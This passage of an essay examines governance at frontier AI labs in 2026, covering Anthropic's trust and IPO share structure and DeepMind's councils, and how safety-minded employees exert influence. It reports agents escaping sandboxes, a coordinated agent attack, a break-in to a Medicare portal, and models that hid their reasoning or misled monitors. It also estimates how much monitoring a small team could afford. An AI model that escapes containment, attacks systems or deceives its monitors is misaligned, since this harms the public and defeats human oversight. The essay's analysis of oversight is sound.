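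The trust's appointees have not always been a majority of Anthropic's board. In April 2026 the company announced that they had become one with the arrival of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. So while Anthropic was dealing with its own runaway agents last summer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

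There is also no public record of the trust delaying a model. At least in its 2025 version, Anthropic's safety framework required the board to consult the trust before changing it. The trustees therefore presumably had a chance to object in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it is unclear whether any did. Anthropic has presented this year's pauses as decisions by the company.

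Stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for an experimental design, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. A reasonable argument for it is that five people who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes, which nobody could otherwise correct. But it also lets people with money at stake remove the trust when it gets in their way. When loops examined the charter, it contained no such override, so the provision must have been in the separate trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, so outsiders did not know how large a majority was required.

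### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the trust's four board seats alone but changed who controls the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, so the founders can elect those three directors by themselves. According to the filing, public investors generally won't be able to affect any vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' vote, and that the special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

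This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to move faster. Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, but Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that both hold a class of stock with no general vote. Under Delaware law, though, holders of as little as $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance its duties properly. In principle, they could sue over too little caution as well as too little profit. But courts give a lot of latitude to directors who have informed themselves and have no personal stake in the decision.

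Employees other than the founders also received special shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares in advance as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the listing gave insiders a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff improvised in 2023. An employee vote could protect Anthropic's mission from a bad set of trustees, but it could also block a halt that would cut the value of the employees' shares.

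Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four members in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are accomplished, and Bernanke may know a good deal about unpopular decisions, but none of them is mainly an AI safety researcher. The original trustees included one, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The current trustees would depend more on Anthropic, or on outsiders such as METR, to tell them when a model was dangerous.

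The fifth seat was vacant because its holder, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper. But trustees are less independent if the company they supervise may later hire them. An easy remedy would be to ban them from taking such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust.

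KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, according to the filings, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Zinner notes that this committee also receives advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A decision to slow down would surely count as strategy, so the trustees could impose one only through their directors.

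### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose listed parent, Alphabet, has no public benefit purpose in its charter. No trust or charity controls Google DeepMind. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but Google never disclosed the members. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google paid for its research and supplied its computing power.

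Google DeepMind's safety bodies are now internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, the company draws up a response plan when a model's test results reach an alert threshold. Bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council then review and approve the plan. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI council. People like Legg know far more about the models than an outside trustee could, and they can intervene before a release. But they work for the company they are checking, and their superiors at Google and Alphabet can overrule them. The framework does not require the councils to publish their decisions, so outsiders have no reliable way to know how many models the councils have held back.

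Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and other established businesses, so it could afford a long delay to a Gemini model more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could afford a similar one. Its directors can legally order such a delay, but they have no special duty to put safety ahead of profit.

### The accord's board committee

Every company that signed the White House accord would add an independent board committee to oversee the three other layers that Mascellino describes. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen had already discussed requiring AI startups to have board committees on safety and security.

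The accord would help mainly by giving directors more information. At Google, an outside auditor could take a finding to Alphabet's directors without going through Google DeepMind's management. The accord would change less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have board-level safety committees. Even there, a regular report from an auditor would help part-time directors who have no staff. But the accord does not give the committee a veto, and whoever controls the board can replace the committee's members. At Meta, that person is Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

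| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | What it is told | Who can replace or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Model releases. Its power over training is unclear | Safety evaluations before major releases. The chair may observe company board meetings | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | Nothing directly, but it elects and removes four of seven directors | Advance notice of certain major actions | A stockholder supermajority under the 2023 design. Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing |
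| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Response plans that they do not approve | Test results that reach alert thresholds | Management at Google and Alphabet |
| The accord's board committee | Each company's board | Nothing specified | Reports from control teams and from internal and external auditors | The board and whoever elects it |

### Legal authority and usable power

A board can order a halt to training, but the halt lasts only if the staff, money and computing power don't go elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI's directors were about to lose all three to Microsoft.

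Money is harder to withdraw from Anthropic today. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale and a private sale alongside it. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares to one another, but they can't take that money back. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the 12 months from the end of September. At that rate, the proceeds would cover nearly 20 months of commitments without any revenue. Wages and other costs would shorten that period, but Anthropic could still afford a delay of six weeks or even six months.

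An indefinite stop would be different, because Anthropic expected rapid growth when it made roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its suppliers hold shares without general votes, but their contracts govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns part of it and competes with it. Zinner says no supplier is known to have used these rights to pressure the company.

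Even if the Foundation halted OpenAI's next training run, Microsoft could keep working with the models it already had and hire the researchers who left. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and had rights to use its models until 2032.

Staff are the hardest to retain, since no charter can make them stay. Their reaction to a decision probably depends on how much they stand to lose and whether they believe the reason for it. That may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance when it asked for delays, while the old board faced a revolt within a weekend. Directors who expect to need a longer halt could prepare, for example, by agreeing with employees beforehand on the test results that would trigger one. OpenAI's board did not even have a permanent successor ready when it dismissed Altman, and it appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

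## How safety-minded employees gain and lose influence

OpenAI's staff could reverse their board's decision in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Employees who want their company to slow down have the same bargaining power in principle, but they are rarely as united, and none of them can veto a training run. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice.

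Managers listen more carefully to employees who might leave. But the employees who care most about a problem tend to leave first, and the organisation then loses its best critics. Loyalty, as Hirschman called it, keeps some of them there long enough to complain.

Hirschman also described how people can become trapped in an organisation that endangers the public. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, they would still live with the danger after leaving, so they may stay to prevent the worst. The worse the organisation gets, the stronger that reason seems. Hirschman was thinking partly of American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Safety researchers at AI companies often give a similar reason for staying, and it can justify staying at even the most reckless company.

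### Sources of influence

Employees have influence first of all because few people can do their work. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites high salaries and fast hiring as signs that AI companies are short of talent. A manager who would need months to replace a researcher has a reason to keep that researcher happy. This advantage may not last, because people have less bargaining power when a model can do their work. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. A newer 80,000 Hours page for staff at frontier AI companies, *What should you do next?*, warns that their influence "may disappear soon".

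Staff who run safety tests have a different kind of influence. They choose what to test, how hard to push the model and how to describe the result. Because safety frameworks tie safeguards to test results, testers can force executives to make decisions that testers have no authority to make themselves. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August after concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion that relied on evidence from its staff. But testers can misjudge a danger, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack.

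Evidence can also persuade colleagues who have no interest in safety as a cause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face attack began a broader shift in how the companies thought about building larger models safely. Researchers had warned about runaway agents for years, but an actual attack was much more convincing. A controlled demonstration of the same behaviour might have persuaded people earlier and without a victim.

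Employees' ties to potential recruits give them influence because the pool of researchers is small and many of them know one another. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on recruits choosing companies with good practices, but a company can also lose recruits when a respected employee tells friends not to work there.

A threat to leave is the most powerful source of influence and the hardest to use. Altman's supporters had job offers from Microsoft and a financial interest in his return. Someone who threatens to quit over safety usually has neither and may have to give up valuable shares.

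Employees at different companies can strengthen one another's position by showing where they stand. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI. They accused the government of dividing the companies through fear that a rival would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). This also describes the race between AI companies well. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, so knowing that colleagues elsewhere agree is evidently not enough.

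### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris considers what a handful of worried employees could do if their company didn't much care. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He imagines a company in a great hurry, where ten employees take seriously the possibility that the company's own models might work against it. Its leaders talk about AI risk but don't take that possibility seriously.

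Shlegeris suggests that a careful developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use. The ten safety-minded employees can't hope to meet that standard, but they can gather concrete evidence of danger, install safeguards that make an escape less likely, and research how to build a model that people could reasonably trust with more of the work.

The ten safety-minded employees in Shlegeris's scenario have little political capital, so everything they do has to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safeguards must therefore use few of the company's resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of its computing power. The safeguards must also require almost no effort from other staff, because the company will drop anything that slows colleagues down. The ten can use complicated methods if they can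 run them entirely within their own team.

People outside a careless company can help. If the company leads the field, Shlegeris thinks safety researchers at its competitors should work on methods it could easily adopt. If it is one of several equally advanced companies, he thinks its ten safety-minded employees should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave research that any company could use to people elsewhere.

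Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* thought it too optimistic. One argued that almost anything useful the ten did would disturb other people's work, since even a monitoring team has to bother others for information. The commenter also guessed that the ten would get perhaps 0.3% of the computing power, because the company would value their work less than other research. Others expected managers to keep safety-minded employees away from risky projects or stop hiring them. If AI does most of the research, a small trusted group could also build the most dangerous system without telling anyone else.

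The number of agents the ten can monitor depends on their computing budget. Suppose that internal agents use 30% of a company's computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, so monitoring every agent that way would take about 6% of the company's total. With 3%, the ten could monitor half the agents, and with 0.3%, one in twenty.

Monitoring a random one in twenty agents might still be enough to catch something like the Hugging Face attack, because the sample would have included about 35 of the roughly 700 agents that took part. It would probably have missed the lone agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Small teams can therefore do more about large, coordinated failures than about those involving a single agent, if their monitors detect bad behaviour and somebody acts on the warning.

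Shlegeris writes that ten safety-minded employees are "much better than zero", which seems right if the ten are well chosen. Ten safety researchers picked at random might produce good papers that nobody at the company used. Shlegeris accepts that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team started with far more support than Shlegeris's ten. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge and a goal of working out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that point.

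That promise was less generous than it sounded, because a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be a shrinking share of the total as the company grew. If the total tripled every year, the team's share would fall from 20% to under 1% after three years, even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised it, according to reports cited by 80,000 Hours. In spring 2024 several senior members left, complaining of a lack of support. Jan Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Ilya Sutskever, the team's most senior supporter, had already lost his board seat after voting to dismiss Sam Altman, so he had much less power than when OpenAI made the promise.

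The promise had no annual schedule, and nobody outside the company could check it. A better one would give the safety team a share of each month's computing power and let an embedded evaluator publish how much the team received.

The departures drew a lot of attention to safety at OpenAI, and by the end of May 2024 its board had formed the Safety and Security Committee. The departures also removed some of the people best able to object to the company's next decision. Leike stayed in the field by moving to Anthropic, but OpenAI lost one of its most senior internal critics.

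### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The departures also exposed that OpenAI had pressed people who left to sign agreements not to criticise the company. They risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused, and could not acknowledge that the agreement existed if they signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. OpenAI stopped the practice in May 2024 after a public outcry.

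Under the agreements, a researcher could leave (Hirschman's "exit"), but managers, colleagues and the public would not learn why, so the departure would put little pressure on the company.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They wrote that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", but that confidentiality agreements let employees complain only to the companies. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* gives the recent closure of the Superalignment team as background to the letter.

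The signatories asked companies to support open criticism and to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk. They wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed.

The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories came from conduct that was not yet illegal. For example, it was legal to train a model that might escape human control.

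### What whistleblower law protects

California has since filled part of that gap. SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law, and it requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The European Union protects more people, but mainly against retaliation for reporting breaches of EU law. The United States appears to have no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers, so staff currently have to rely on general laws, such as those on securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would add specific protection.

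| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company or the authorities. The public too, if they fail to act or the danger is imminent |
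| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US federal) | Employees of companies with listed shares | Suspected securities fraud, such as misleading investors | Managers, federal agencies or Congress |

Anthropic's share sale in November gave its staff a protection that OpenAI's staff don't yet have. If an employee believed Anthropic was hiding a serious danger from investors, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect them for reporting it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's rules also forbid any company, listed or not, to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission.

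These laws still leave much of what AI employees want to say unprotected. Someone who trains models but isn't responsible for managing catastrophic risk may fall outside SB 53's special protection. The law also doesn't protect posting on social media or talking to a reporter, which is how most recent warnings have reached the public. It is unclear whether "we should wait until we understand this model better" describes a specific and substantial danger. Congress could help by protecting every employee and contractor, and by naming an agency with enough technical staff to judge their reports.

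### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years after 13 people signed "Right to Warn", 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, the day it was published. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but CNN reported that they had urged the government to slow AI (Gold).

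The letter also did not mention extinction, say when slowing would become necessary or commit any company to do anything. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks this was the right choice because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. He quotes a much harsher reading by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Soares objects that a reader will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories mean AI that replaces humanity. He writes that the authorities would close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about it.

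Mowshowitz also reproduces a count of signatures by company from later the same day:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind (count may include other Google staff) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, since the employee counts include people in sales, legal and other departments. Many senior people also signed, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

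The employees who signed the letter may not have been opposing their managers much. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Signing took much less courage than it had in 2024, when nearly half of the signatories hid their names. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can influence an unwilling employer.

The statement did let employees see how many colleagues at rival companies shared their worries. That is valuable in a race because each company justifies its speed partly by what it expects the others to do. Some signatories went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

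### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no one else to get there first (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

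Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up that equity made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, although he still held equity in OpenAI. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Anthropic researchers had left with warnings before. Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research there, resigned in February, in the same week as the departures from OpenAI that *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes. In a letter quoted by PC Gamer, Sharma wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he was vague about which decisions he had in mind, so a manager who wanted to respond would hardly have known what to change.

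Coxon was clearer about the danger, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing either. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought Anthropic was sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China.

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon had similarly written that executives who sound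 measured in the press express fear in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

If Marks and Coxon are right, employees at Anthropic gain little by arguing that AI is dangerous, because their bosses already believe it and carry on for fear that a less careful competitor will win if they stop. Employees may do better to argue about particular decisions, such as whether a training run can wait for better monitoring, or to show that staff at rival companies would support the same delay.

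### The debate about training in November

By November some employees were questioning whether to train new models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at both companies. The sources described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

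Another option was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies, which would protect the public from misuse but would not stop agents from escaping during testing. It could also let a company keep using its best model to build a better one while outsiders saw less and less of its models. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

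Mills's sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the companies, so nobody can tell what share of the staff wanted to stop. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei confirmed some of the account in his 30 November essay, where he mentioned Anthropic's delays to releases and pretraining.

Several employees feared executives would put profit first, and some said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's claim that the most senior people are the most worried. Both could be true if executives fear a distant catastrophe but don't see the daily failures that researchers see in tests. A regular meeting where test staff could speak directly to the board's safety committee would help with that.

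The report also brought the employees attention in Washington. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from them directly (Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026)). At a congressional hearing, staff could testify under oath about what they had seen, and their evidence would be easier to weigh than anonymous quotations.

### Whether to join at all

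People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work at the companies building it. One argument for joining is that safety researchers inside a company have more computing power and can study stronger models, which outsiders may have to wait months to see. Insiders can also change how the company trains and monitors those models.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is an unusually careful first-person version of this case. Carlsmith had spent years writing about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and joined Anthropic to help decide Claude's character and values. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He also argues that a person can do good at a harmful company, so Anthropic's overall effect doesn't settle whether he should work there.

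He admits that working at Anthropic has several drawbacks. The company already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and he is adding to that concentration, which could make them think alike and leave other places short of talent. His presence may also make the company look more trustworthy than he thinks it is. He therefore published his disagreements, including that he worries more about misaligned AI than he thinks most of Anthropic's leaders and staff do. He also arranged to write freely about AI as long as he speaks only for himself, and he needs Anthropic's approval only to write about his work there. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave.

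*Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that one person who joins a company of a thousand, with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, will not influence it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety. The post's author says in the comments that placing safety people at OpenAI seemed reasonable in 2016, when the company was small, but that the commercial race after ChatGPT made safety teams expendable.

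The author thinks the greatest drawback of safety-minded people working at AI companies is silence. People who work at an AI company, hope to work at one or have friends there may stop criticising it, so the public hears less about the danger. If all the safety-minded employees quit, the author expects almost nothing to change inside the companies but the movement outside to become much clearer.

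Hubinger shows that insiders can speak publicly. His estimate made news largely because, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, Anthropic pays him to work on the problem. Dean Ball, whose plan for private certification came out before he joined OpenAI, has also publicly admitted that OpenAI lacks a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But a company can tolerate a lot of gloomy talk if it doesn't affect training, and may even benefit from it, since frank employees make the company seem more honest.

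The worry about corruption is harder to answer because people are bad judges of their own motives. One commenter on the post suggests that nearly everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, though they can't all be right. High pay makes the problem worse, because an employee whose research might show that training should stop stands to lose money if the company listens, and so do most of that employee's friends at work. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his equity lose value. Other precautions include spending much less than one earns, keeping friends outside the industry, and writing down in advance what would make one quit.

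Joining a company also speeds it up, though one person usually adds little. If progress were proportional to staff numbers, one more employee at a company of 5,567 would bring forward a year's progress by about an hour and a half. Good safety work could easily outweigh this. But a leading pretraining researcher adds far more than the average employee, and the effect grows when many people make the same choice. On the same crude assumption, the 546 Anthropic employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" account for about five weeks of progress a year, not far short of Anthropic's six-week delay. If the signatories left, new hires would make up some of the loss, but the signatories have considerable bargaining power if they act together.

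80,000 Hours sums up its advice on joining AI companies, last substantially updated in August 2024, as "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in alignment, security and safety policy, and advises against most others unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. It isn't persuaded by the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, since the company presumably hired the person it thought would do it best. It also says that hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join, and that anyone who joins should be ready to quit. The organisation discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

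80,000 Hours' newer page is aimed partly at people who already work at frontier companies and encourages them to use their influence while they have it. It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained what the page calls "meaningful clarifications and commitments". The other two, Kokotajlo and Jade Leung (now a senior official at the UK AI Security Institute), had their influence after leaving. So knowledge gained inside a company may be most useful to someone who later works outside it.

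This advice seems sensible for a specialist who would run safety tests or improve monitoring, particularly at a company with few such specialists. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay advises people not to leave companies with very few safety staff, but sees less need for one more at Anthropic. The case is much weaker for someone who would spend years making models more capable in the hope of gaining influence later. By then the company may need that person less, and the person may have come to agree with the company.

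### Evidence that staff changed a decision

It is hard to show that employees changed a company's course, because incidents, competitors and executives' own worries push in the same direction at the same time. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for pacing. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention during those four days. But Amodei gave other reasons, and his essay was long and included a detailed plan, so work on it probably began before Coxon's post.

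Incidents have a clearer record of slowing AI development than arguments do. According to Nolan, OpenAI started training a model considerably more powerful than Astra on 28 August. On 6 September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote publicly that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His warning is not known to have stopped the training. Later in September an agent escaped from its sandbox, and OpenAI halted training within days. If a chief scientist's public warning had less effect than one escape, a junior researcher's memo probably has even less, unless it contains evidence that others can't ignore.

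The strongest example of employees getting their way is OpenAI's decision to drop its exit agreements. Staff objected to a specific practice that the company had been enforcing, and the company gave way soon after the objections became public. But dropping the agreements was a much smaller concession than delaying a model would have been.

Convincing evidence that employees influenced the pace of development would include a dated plan to train or release a model, a written objection from staff, and a later decision that followed the objection even though doing so disadvantaged the company. The evidence would be stronger if no incident or new law had come between the objection and the decision. A company could log formal safety objections and let embedded evaluators publish how many the company accepted, rejected or ignored, without revealing technical details. Rejected objections matter as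 much as accepted ones, since a company that advertises only its concessions will look more responsive than it is.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining would be a good first case to examine. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it. The company had already mentioned the delay in its reply to Mills, so her article can't have caused it, but the internal debate she described might have. METR's team at Anthropic could ask who first proposed the delay, when, and whether the company had already decided to wait.
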